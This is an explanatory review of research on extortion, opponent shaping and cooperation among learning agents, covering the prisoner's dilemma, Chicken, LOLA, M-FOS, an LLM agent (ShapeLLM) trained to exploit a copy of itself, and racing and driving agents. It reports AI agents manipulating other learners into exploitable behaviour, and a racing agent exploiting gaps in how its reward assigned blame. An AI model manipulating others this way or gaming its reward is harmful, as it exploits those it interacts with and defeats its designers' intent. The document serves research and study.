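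But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result from experiments where the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorters averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may have stopped resisting because they realised a computer wouldn't give way, or they may have needed more rounds to learn. Either way, a person's refusal to accept unfair terms isn't a reliable defence against a program that never changes its strategy.

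### Why generosity does better in large populations

When two extorters meet, each player's rule requires it to gain three times as much as the other, measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Both rules can hold only if neither player gains anything, so both get 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this outcome is the equivalent of a crash between two committed drivers.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied what happens when strategies that score well spread through a population. They found that extortion did badly in all but the smallest populations, while *generous* zero-determinant strategies could replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy and resist replacement.

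A generous player can build its rule the way an extorter does but measure payoffs from 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, instead of 1. Suppose it uses (own payoff − 3) − 2 × (opponent's payoff − 3), divided by 10. It then always cooperates after mutual cooperation and cooperates 30% of the time after the opponent exploits it. If the opponent's average falls short of 3, the generous player's average falls short by twice as much. Combining this rule with the extorter's gives the following scores for the row player.

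| | Against an extorter | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorter** | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| **Generous player** | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The extorter beats the generous player 2.2 to 1.4 when they play each other. But the generous player scores more against each type of opponent than an extorter does, so in a large population it has the higher average however common extorters are. In a population of two, each player's only opponent is the other, so the extorter comes out ahead. The title of a 2012 paper on the same subject, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, refers to this difference.

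Extorters could avoid harming each other if they recognised other extorters and cooperated with them. The same paper argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

Each player in these models keeps the same rule for life instead of learning, and selection acts on its average score across the population. Against naive learners, an extorter gets 3.73, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so extortion can still succeed when most of the population adapts to whoever it meets. Selection favours generosity when extorters keep meeting players that don't give in completely, including other extorters. The theory is most complete for games that go on indefinitely. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) note in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that researchers understand it less well when later rounds count for less or players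 have long memories.

### Slow learning as a partial commitment

A player can benefit from changing its strategy slowly, even if the strategy isn't completely fixed. Suppose two naive learners play Chicken, with a crash again worth −10, and one changes its strategy ten times as much as the other in response to the same advantage. Both start by going straight 20% of the time. At that rate, going straight earns each of them 1 point less on average than swerving, so both begin to swerve more.

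Suppose the slow learner changes its probability of going straight by 0.2 percentage points for each point of advantage, and the fast learner changes its own by 2. After six updates, the fast learner is down to 8%, while the slow one is still at 19%. Because the fast learner goes straight less than 10% of the time, the slow learner does better by going straight than by swerving, so it starts to go straight more often. Eventually the slow learner always goes straight and the fast learner always swerves.

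Biologists call this the *Red King effect*. In a partnership between two species, the one that evolves more slowly may get the larger share of the benefits. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* applies the idea to corals and the algae that live inside them. In this account, the slower-evolving coral repeatedly forces the algae to evolve back towards generosity, but the paper notes that testing such models will require more data. If the faster-evolving species gains more instead, it is called the *Red Queen effect*.

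Learning slowly isn't always an advantage, even in Chicken. If both learners start by going straight 5% of the time, going straight is at first the better choice for both. The fast learner passes 10% while the slow one is still near 5%, so the slow learner starts to swerve more and eventually always yields. In both examples, the slow learner in effect commits itself to the side of 10% on which it began, which helps only if it began by being aggressive. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) likewise finds that the advantage can pass from the slower species to the faster one, depending on the payoffs, the rewards each side offers and the number of partners.

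Littman and Stone noticed that this gives players in Chicken an "incentive to act stupid". Each wants the other to adapt first, so each has a reason to delay learning for as long as possible. The choice of when to learn is therefore itself a game of Chicken. If only one player delays, the other learns to give way, but if both delay, they keep crashing until one of them starts to learn.

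## Agents trained to shape how their opponents learn

In the game of Chicken, a driver who always goes straight can teach a naive learner to swerve, but somebody has to choose that strategy in advance. In opponent shaping, designers change what an agent's reward covers so that it learns to find such strategies itself.

An ordinary RL agent maximises its score against the opponent's current policy. A shaping agent's reward also includes its scores in later games, after the opponent has learned from the earlier ones. Suppose the agent plays 100 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a naive learner that updates its policy after each one. If the agent always defects, it may score up to 5 points a round at first, but the learner soon defects too, and the agent scores 1 point a round in the remaining games. The agent scores more in total if its early play gives the learner a higher score for cooperating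 than for defecting.

An agent trained to shape how its opponent learns is in effect playing one long game in which each move is a whole policy and the opponent's learning is part of the rules. Methods differ mainly in how much of this game they take into account.

### LOLA looks one learning step ahead

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the approach in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), and researchers call their method LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable numbers in the agent's and the opponent's policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their average scores. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

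V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the next learning step of a naive opponent, and α is the size of that step. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, give the resulting update. Written in terms of scores, it changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁) × (∂V₁/∂θ₂).

- **∂V₁/∂θ₁** is the naive learner's update. It measures how the agent's score changes with its own policy if the opponent stays the same.
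- **∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁** measures how a change in the agent's policy alters the opponent's next learning step.
- **∂V₁/∂θ₂** measures how much a change in the opponent's policy is worth to the agent.

The shaping term is the product of the last two. For example, suppose a crash in Chicken scores −10, both drivers go straight 20% of the time, and α is 0.1. If the agent goes straight one percentage point more often, it loses 0.01 points against the current opponent, so a naive learner would swerve more. But it also lowers the opponent's next step by one percentage point, which gains the agent 0.03 points. The net gain is 0.02, so the LOLA agent goes straight more often.

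### Tit-for-tat and arrogance

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term makes defection even more attractive. An opponent gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so it learns to defect faster when the agent cooperates more.

In the repeated game, by contrast, the agent can respond to the previous round. Suppose both players currently cooperate half the time. Each time the opponent cooperates instead of defecting, it gives up 1.5 points on average. If this makes the agent cooperate in the next round, the opponent gains 3.5 points on average. A naive opponent will therefore learn to cooperate if the agent is at least 43 percentage points (1.5/3.5) more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The agent benefits when the opponent cooperates, so the shaping term widens this gap. The gap is widest when the agent always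 copies the opponent's last move.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat. Each agent is trained to maximize only its own score, yet both receive close to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

In Chicken, the same update is disastrous when two LOLA agents meet. Suppose both drivers in the example above start out going straight at the same rate p. The ordinary term is then 1 − 10p and the shaping term is 1 + 10p, so they always add to 2. Both drivers go straight more and more often until they crash every time.

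Lu and colleagues found much the same in their version of Chicken, where each player gets −100 in a crash. LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, close to the maximum of 1. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds.

*COLA* (2022) calls this kind of behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA agent acts as though it can shape the other without being shaped itself. The agents behave this way because LOLA assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when the opponent also uses LOLA. The mistake does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where rewarding cooperation benefits both agents, but in Chicken each agent expects the other to yield and neither does.

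LOLA can also move away from a stable outcome that ordinary learning would keep. A successor called stable opponent shaping reduces the shaping term near such points. *LOQA* (2024) describes it as a blend of LOLA and a more stable method called look-ahead. Both LOLA and stable opponent shaping can still settle on the worse of two equilibria. Qiao and colleagues report that in the stag hunt, both tend to settle where each player gets 1, although another equilibrium gives each 4.

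### M-FOS learns over many updates

LOLA needs to know the opponent's rewards and learning rule, and it looks only a step or so ahead. Lu and colleagues designed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) to avoid both problems. It has two loops:

1. In the *inner loop*, the agent and its opponent play a complete repeated game, each using a fixed policy.
2. The opponent then updates its policy with its own learning rule. M-FOS looks at both players' last policies and outputs the policy it will use in the next game.
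3. After 100 such games, the *outer loop* adjusts the network that chooses M-FOS's policies, so that its total score over all 100 rises.

Because the outer loop uses ordinary trial and error, M-FOS doesn't need a formula for how the opponent learns. It can learn, for example, that giving up reward in the first ten games leads to a larger gain over the next ninety.

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The table shows the row player's average score.

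| | Against M-FOS | Against naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | −1.01 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| **Naive learner** | −2.14 | −1.98 | −1.52 |
| **LOLA** | −2.09 | −1.30 | −1.09 |

M-FOS scored higher against the naive learner than it would have through mutual cooperation. The learner scored lower than it would have by always defecting, a result that the kind of extortion strategy Press and Dyson described can't produce. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative, then switched repeatedly between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner changed its policy only slightly after each game, so it was always responding to a policy that M-FOS had already changed.

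To remove this advantage, the researchers trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and play nearly the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and its policy was close to a true extortion strategy. Slow learning therefore explains why the naive learner's score fell below −2, but it doesn't explain why the naive learner gave in to extortion.

The success against LOLA is less secure because it depended on the optimisation method. The researchers trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better result for each opponent. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best networks, produced the −0.73 in the table. With PPO, a standard RL algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation rather than exploitation.

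In Chicken, M-FOS scored 0.97 against the naive learner but −0.94 against LOLA, which scored 0.87. M-FOS had to play its first game with a random policy, and LOLA usually committed to going straight after a single update, so yielding was M-FOS's best option by the time it could choose a policy. When the researchers let M-FOS choose its opening policy as well, it could commit first, and it scored 0.5 while LOLA scored −1.5.

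### What happens when two M-FOS agents meet

Two M-FOS agents that train together from the start are two learners in a larger mixed-motive game, and the result depends heavily on their starting points. Lu and colleagues therefore trained each M-FOS agent against only naive learners at first, then slowly raised its chance of facing another M-FOS agent until it faced only M-FOS agents.

After this training, the pair averaged −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma, almost exactly the score for mutual cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. In Chicken they averaged −0.01, so they almost never crashed. An algorithm that exploited naive learners had learned to cooperate with its equals. Lu and colleagues didn't explain why starting with naive learners should help.

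### Two kinds of memory

When policies become too complex to write down directly, M-FOS needs one network to choose policies and another to play the game. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of this design matter. They distinguished *history* (what has happened in the current game) from *context* (what has happened across earlier games while the opponent was learning).

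An agent needs history to know what its opponent just did, as tit-for-tat requires, and context to notice how the opponent is changing. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays the same way in every game can't do better than choosing at random, because a learner will find the best response to any other fixed strategy. An agent with context can see that the learner has moved towards paper and switch to scissors.

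Khan and colleagues' method, Shaper, gives one recurrent network both kinds of memory. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from each step to the next. Shaper keeps those numbers when a game ends and clears them only after a full series of games, when a new opponent arrives.

The experiments compared Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, an earlier method whose network has no memory of its own. Each agent trained with naive learners. In two of the three games, players need a sequence of actions, instead of a single move, to cooperate or to choose a side of a coin. The third is the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each cell in the table shows the shaping agent's score and then the learner's.

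| | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | Matching pennies on a grid | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4, 21.5 | 0.14, −0.14 | 4.6, −3.4 |
| M-FOS | 15.5, 23.9 | 0.11, −0.11 | 3.1, 2.3 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2, 24.4 | 0.00, 0.00 | 5.4, −4.2 |

The M-FOS figures are for the version trained with evolution strategies, which did better than the version trained by RL. In matching pennies, the Good Shepherd gained nothing, as expected from the argument about context. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, one pair of naive learners earned 5.6 points each, and all three methods led to far higher scores. Shaper earned much more than the other two methods did, but its partner also did well, so shaping a naive learner doesn't always leave it worse off.

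The Good Shepherd earned the most in the Coin Game despite lacking memory. Khan and colleagues conclude that the game is a poor test, because simple strategies can shape opponents in it. Lu and colleagues had used the game as evidence that M-FOS works in complex environments.

### A language model that exploits a copy of itself

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the method to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each chose its move by writing a single token such as "C" or "D".

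The victim was a naive learner that updated its weights with PPO after every game of 20 rounds. Its prompt contained the rules and the outcome of the last round. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both players had cooperated. The shaper updated its weights only after five games, to raise its total score over all of them, so its training reflected how the victim had changed between games.

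After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average points per round. The first column gives the result for two naive learners.

| Game | Each naive learner | Shaper | Victim or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both models cooperated often at the start of training. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply and held it at a steady level, which was enough to keep the victim cooperating. Finally, it slowly withdrew its remaining cooperation until, in nearly every round, it defected and the victim cooperated.

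The victim could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so its final behaviour wasn't a sensible response to extortion. One possible explanation is that by the last phase it hardly ever tried defecting, and so got little evidence that defecting would earn more. It also did worse than it could have in matching pennies, where choosing at random would have averaged zero. The results therefore show how badly this particular learner could go wrong, but don't measure how much a shaper can extract in general.

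In Chicken, the shaper quickly stopped swerving and the victim learned to yield. Two naive learners also ended up with one driver yielding to the other, but which one yielded varied from run to run. Shaping ensured that the shaper benefited from an inequality that also arose without it.

To check whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt was responsible, the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a similar summary of the current game, but this didn't produce the effect. Shapers also exploited victims that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though they had to cooperate for longer when the victim started out less cooperative. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each victim, so these tests don't show that a trained shaper can exploit an opponent it has never met.

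The same method produced cooperation when the incentives favoured it. In the stag hunt, two naive learners settled on the safe but poor outcome in 90% of runs, whereas a shaper consistently led its partner to the better one. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. The shaper then led the naive learner to cooperate, and the learner's average reward was 2.86 instead of 1.

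### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why M-FOS agents cooperate with each other. Its *learning-aware* agents play several successive games and can observe how the other side changes before they update their own weights. Naive agents see only the current game and update after each one.

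Their explanation has three steps:

1. A learning-aware agent that trains with naive learners discovers extortion, even if it starts by always defecting.
2. When two such agents then train with each other, each one's extortion makes it profitable for the other to cooperate more. Both become more cooperative.
3. In a mixed group, both pressures act at once. Naive learners draw the learning-aware agents away from defection, and the other learning-aware agents draw them away from extortion.

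The simple strategies from the previous section illustrate why the mixture matters. The table shows the row player's average score with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It uses the same extortionate and generous rules as before, and a naive learner that has finished adapting to its partner.

| | Always defects | Naive learner | Extorter | Generous player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
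| **Extorter** | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| **Generous player** | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

In a group where everyone always defects, an agent gains nothing by switching to extortion and loses by becoming generous, so everyone keeps defecting. If the group also contains naive learners, an agent that extorts them scores 3.7 with them instead of 1. Once the other learning-aware agents have become extorters, an agent scores more with them by being generous than by extorting, as in the previous section, and this remains true after they become generous.

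If an agent must use one rule with everyone, and the other learning-aware agents are extorters, switching to generosity increases its reward only if naive learners make up less than about 35% of its partners. Above that share, the gains from extortion outweigh the losses. The trained agents don't have to use one rule with everyone, because they can infer a partner's type from its behaviour and respond accordingly.

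Meulemans and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they calculated the agents' scores exactly. Mixed groups learned to cooperate, while groups made up only of learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. In the latter groups, no agent changes its weights while the others can observe it, so the agents see no evidence that cooperating now affects what a partner will learn.

This also explains the training schedule that Lu and colleagues used. Their M-FOS agents first learned to extort naive learners and were then paired with each other, which matches the order of the first two steps.

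This explanation implies, surprisingly, that LOLA agents should cooperate less with each other when they look further ahead. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its opponent's current policy. After a few simulated learning steps, this learner still behaves much like the real opponent, so the agent faces both pressures at once. After many steps, the learner no longer resembles the real opponent, and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated few steps and scored lower against each other when they simulated many. When the researchers froze a policy from a run with 20 simulated steps and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner.

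### Crediting an action for what it teaches

Exact calculations are possible only in small games. For larger ones, Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, a learning rule that accounts for RL agents normally learning from many games at once.

Suppose a naive learner updates its policy using 100 parallel games. One action by the learning-aware agent affects only one of these games, so it contributes about a hundredth of the update. But the updated policy plays in all 100 of the next games. An agent that considers only later games in the same series will mistake this influence for noise. COALA-PG credits the action with future rewards from all 100 series and gives the rewards from the current game a correspondingly small weight.

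The researchers trained recurrent networks with this rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they had. When the researchers trained the same networks with the M-FOS rule, which gives the current game too much weight, the whole group ended up defecting. Cooperation thus depended both on who was in the group and on how accurately the algorithm measured the agents' influence.

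They also used a simplified version of Cleanup, a game in which apples grow faster when somebody cleans a polluted river. Each of the two players would rather collect apples while the other cleans, and can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG agents taught naive partners to zap less and to do more than their share of the cleaning. These partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples. When two COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly and zapped even less.

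### Cooperation without a separate group of naive learners

The mixed groups in these experiments needed both fast-learning naive agents and slower learning-aware ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that one agent can fill both roles. A network with memory can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. RL also changes its weights over the course of training, so the agent learns quickly within each game and slowly across games.

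Weis and colleagues trained such agents in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed partners, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agents received no label identifying their partner.

One of the two training methods was a standard RL algorithm, A2C. In the other, *predictive policy improvement*, a network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, shifts its choices towards moves that score well, and retrains the network on the resulting games. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

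The researchers then reproduced the process one stage at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the varied fixed partners. It learned to work out what kind of partner it had and to switch to the best response within the game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving in ways that made cooperation the frozen agent's best response.
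3. They took two of these extorters and trained them against each other. Each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more during the game, and training then reinforced the change.

The agents ended up defecting when they had no reason to adapt to their partners during a game. This happened when they trained only with each other, and also when the researchers told them at the start of each game which fixed policy they faced, or that they faced another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to learn about its partner during the game, so the partner's play can't influence it. The agents were able to cooperate because adapting to their partners left them open to exploitation.

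The third stage was less reliable with A2C. The two extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell into mutual defection. In the second stage, the A2C extorter had earned about 1.25 points a round from its frozen victim, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation, and its erratic play suggested that it had found a weakness peculiar to that victim. The other method's extorter earned about 0.9 with a more regular strategy. Extortion that relies on one opponent's quirks may give a second extorter less reason to cooperate.

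Weis and colleagues call the result "robust cooperation", and it was consistent across ten runs of the mixed training. This consistency shows robustness to the random starting point of training, but it doesn't show whether others could exploit the final agents. The second stage gives some reason for concern, because a new agent learned to extort an agent that adapted well to every fixed partner.

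They suggest that the result could carry over to large language models, which also learn in context and train on varied material. The evidence so far comes from small networks in one two-player game, where players either cooperate or defect on each move.

### Shaping with less information about the opponent

Many shaping methods need information that a real opponent would keep private. LOQA and a related method, advantage alignment, replace LOLA's calculation of the opponent's learning step with estimates of how valuable each action is to the opponent. This avoids much of the difficult mathematics, but Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that these methods still need information about the opponent whenever they update.

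Lee and colleagues built DUOS, a system in which one network plays the game and a second learns the rule for updating it after each match. The second network sees only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in the match. The researchers trained it to maximise the agent's score over a lifetime of 100 matches, with each lifetime starting from a random policy. After training, the second network stays fixed, and the agent can use it against new opponents without knowing their policies, rewards or learning rules.

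DUOS also trained with a mixture of partners. In the first stage, it spent 40% of lifetimes playing against itself, 40% against naive learners, 10% against partners that almost always cooperated and 10% against partners that almost always defected. In each of six later rounds, the researchers trained an exploiter against the current rule, added it to the mixture and continued training, much as AlphaStar's designers had done with their league.

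In tournaments against established shaping methods, DUOS had the highest average score after the researchers put scores from the different games on a common scale. It also had the highest score when each method played against a copy of itself. However, during self-play training the researchers gave each copy the average of the two copies' scores, which directly rewards a copy for helping its partner. The self-play result is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments by Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues that purely self-interested shapers learn to cooperate with each other.

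## Aggression and cooperation in mixed groups of trained agents

The agents that learned to shape their opponents mostly played small games, in which cooperating takes a single move. In a larger world, an agent has to learn the hundreds of small actions that make up fighting or cooperating. Most agents in these worlds are naive learners. Whether they fight depends on which behaviour the world rewards more, which is easier to learn, and which agents they encountered in training.

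### Fighting over apples

In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hits don't directly change either agent's score. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) varied how quickly apples grew back and how long agents stayed out after being hit twice. In each version, two separate networks learned by Q-learning for 40 million steps.

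The researchers measured aggression by counting how often an agent fired its beam and dividing by the time both agents were in play. Without that division, a successful attacker would look peaceful because it has nobody to shoot at while its rival is out of play. The count includes misses, so it measures attempted harm.

Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when tagged rivals stayed away longer. In a simplified case where one apple grows every 10 steps and two agents share the apples equally, an agent that removes its rival for 100 steps collects 10 apples in that time instead of 5. If it misses one apple while aiming, it still gains 4 overall. If the rival returns after 10 steps, the agent gains only half an apple from its absence, less than it lost by aiming. Tagging is also pointless when apples grow faster than one agent can pick them up, because the rival takes nothing that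 the agent could have had.

Leibo and colleagues attribute the fighting to the environment because the agents had no drive to attack and received no reward for it, so competition for apples was their only reason to fire.

The researchers then paired peaceful agents trained in rich worlds and aggressive agents trained in poor ones in every combination, without training them further. In most versions where the agents' interests conflicted, the average scores had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got.

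### Why larger networks fought more in one game and less in another

The second game, Wolfpack, rewards cooperation. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The researchers measured the average number of wolves present at each capture. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the reward distance was longer. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

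Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on later rewards | More firing | More lone captures |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less firing | Fewer lone captures |
| Larger network | More firing | Fewer lone captures |

In Gathering, attacking is an investment, because the agent gives up time now to have the apples to itself later. The first row may be surprising, since a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually has more reason to cooperate if it cares about later rounds.

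The researchers attribute the result in the last row to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, so a small network may never learn to do it well. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than catching the prey alone. A larger network therefore makes an agent better at the harder behaviour, which is aggression in the apple game and cooperation in Wolfpack.

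This explanation fits the results, although the researchers inferred the difficulty from the rules of each game and didn't measure it separately. A table of payoffs doesn't show this difficulty. Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, yet the same change to the network had opposite effects in the two games.

### Timid and reckless racing

Racing drivers have to compete hard without ramming each other, and the rules about contact are vague. Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's program for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo, had to learn this balance. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they adjusted Sophy's rewards and opponents until human judges accepted its driving.

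| Reward term | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Progress | Rewarded distance covered along the track |
| Passing | Rewarded ground gained on nearby cars and penalised ground lost |
| Any collision | Gave a fixed penalty, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-end collision | Gave a penalty that grew with the square of the speed difference |
| Unsporting collision | Gave an extra penalty for certain collisions on the fastest track, Sarthe |

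When rewarded only for progress, the agent could be too timid. If the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect reward without risking a crash. The reward for passing gave it a reason to overtake.

The researchers then tried to penalise only the collisions that were the agent's fault. The more closely they modelled blame, the more aggressive the agent seemed to the race stewards and test drivers. Wurman and colleagues don't explain why, but an agent that maximises reward will tend to use any kind of contact that the formula doesn't count as its fault. The researchers finally penalised every collision, with extra penalties for the worst ones.

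Simply raising the general penalty didn't work at Sarthe, because the agent became very timid. A car penalized for collisions it didn't cause can protect itself only by keeping its distance. The unsporting-collision penalty solved this by targeting particular behaviour, such as hitting another car from behind or from the side on a straight. When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties in a later test, the agent became much more aggressive, and the judges found it far too unsportsmanlike.

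The choice of opponents also affected the balance. Training only against the game's slower built-in drivers made the agent too aggressive, while training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive. Training only against copies of itself left it unprepared for human mistakes. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent trained only against perfect braking will then hit the car in front and be penalized. In chess or Go, by contrast, an opponent's mistake can only help. The final training group therefore mixed earlier versions of the agent with the built-in drivers.

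Some skills also depended on what opponents did in training. If the car ahead always keeps to the right, the agent learns to overtake only on the left, and a person can easily block it. Wurman and colleagues therefore set up practice situations with simple programmed opponents that drove on a chosen side. The agent also never learned to exploit a human driver's blind spots, because all of its training opponents could see in every direction.

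In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers by 86 points to 70. Sophy's team won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52. Before the rematch, the researchers had improved the group of opponents Sophy trained against, but they had also enlarged the network and changed the training, rewards and inputs, so the result doesn't show how much the new opponents helped. At Sarthe, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

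Sophy's behaviour depended on human selection as well as on its reward and opponents. Performance kept varying between saved versions, so a committee picked versions that seemed competitive and well behaved, and test drivers then raced against them. The crowded start at Sarthe was still difficult. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but races with people began with a lot of bumping. In October the team used a version that handled the start well for the first 2,100 metres, then replaced it with a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race.

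*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that in later work on the game, automatically generated rewards fell into the same categories of progress, passing, collisions and leaving the track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) describes a newer agent that drives from camera images and also went through a selection step. The agent's developers chose the version with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion did in their worst trial. The game's built-in drivers controlled the other 19 cars in those tests, so the tests don't show how the agent would behave around people.

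### Civil driving without a reward for courtesy

Ordinary traffic is also a mixed-motive game, because every driver wants to arrive quickly and nobody wants a crash. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple without human examples. Their simulator, Gigaflow, simulated up to 150 road users in each world, all controlled by one network. Together, these road users drove 1.6 billion kilometres.

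Each agent gained reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane. It lost reward for collisions, for running red lights or stop signs, and for accelerating or changing acceleration too sharply. Although the agents got no specific reward for letting another car in, they learned to merge in turn, get through crowded roundabouts and resolve occasional gridlock. When the researchers blocked all but one lane of a road, the fully trained agents merged into the remaining lane without incident.

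The researchers gave each agent different weights for these rewards, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each agent knew its own weights but not anyone else's, so it couldn't assume that an approaching car would stop. This method provided some of the benefits of a varied population with a single network. *SHRED* (2026) argues that it leaves road users too similar, because pedestrians, cyclists and cars all move according to the same basic model. *SHRED* instead gives each type its own movement, goals and rewards.

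Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, and report that it beat the best specialised program on each. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and the researchers examined these and blamed none on the policy. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and they judged that five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

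These are strong results for an agent that had not trained on the benchmarks, although the researchers judged fault themselves. The maps and starting positions came from real recordings in nuPlan and Waymax, but versions of a simple formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars. The benchmarks therefore test how well the policy copes with unfamiliar programs. They don't test whether it can negotiate with people, even though the researchers describe the tests as driving among human drivers.

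The best-known figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a different test, in which the policy drove only among copies of itself and the researchers set every copy's reward weights to favour safety. The figure is good evidence that the copies can share a road with each other, but it isn't comparable with a human crash rate.

### Who gives way at a junction?

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the agents. The penalty for hitting another vehicle was C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the agent's speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each agent. Reaching a waypoint earned 0.25.

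At 10 metres per second, an agent with C = 0.5 loses 1 point in a collision, as much as it gains from four waypoints, and its run ends, so it can't earn any more. An agent with C = 0.05 loses only 0.1 and keeps going, so risking a collision is worthwhile if it gets the agent to a waypoint sooner. Careful drivers could do little to avoid reckless ones. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a C below 0.1, although only about a fifth of random pairs would include such a vehicle.

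The researchers then set up 63 junctions and roundabouts where two agents would collide if neither slowed down. The agents never collided. The car on the side road gave way in only 41% of cases, even though it had a stop line in front of it, while the car on the main road gave way in 59%. Hiding the stop line changed who yielded in just one case.

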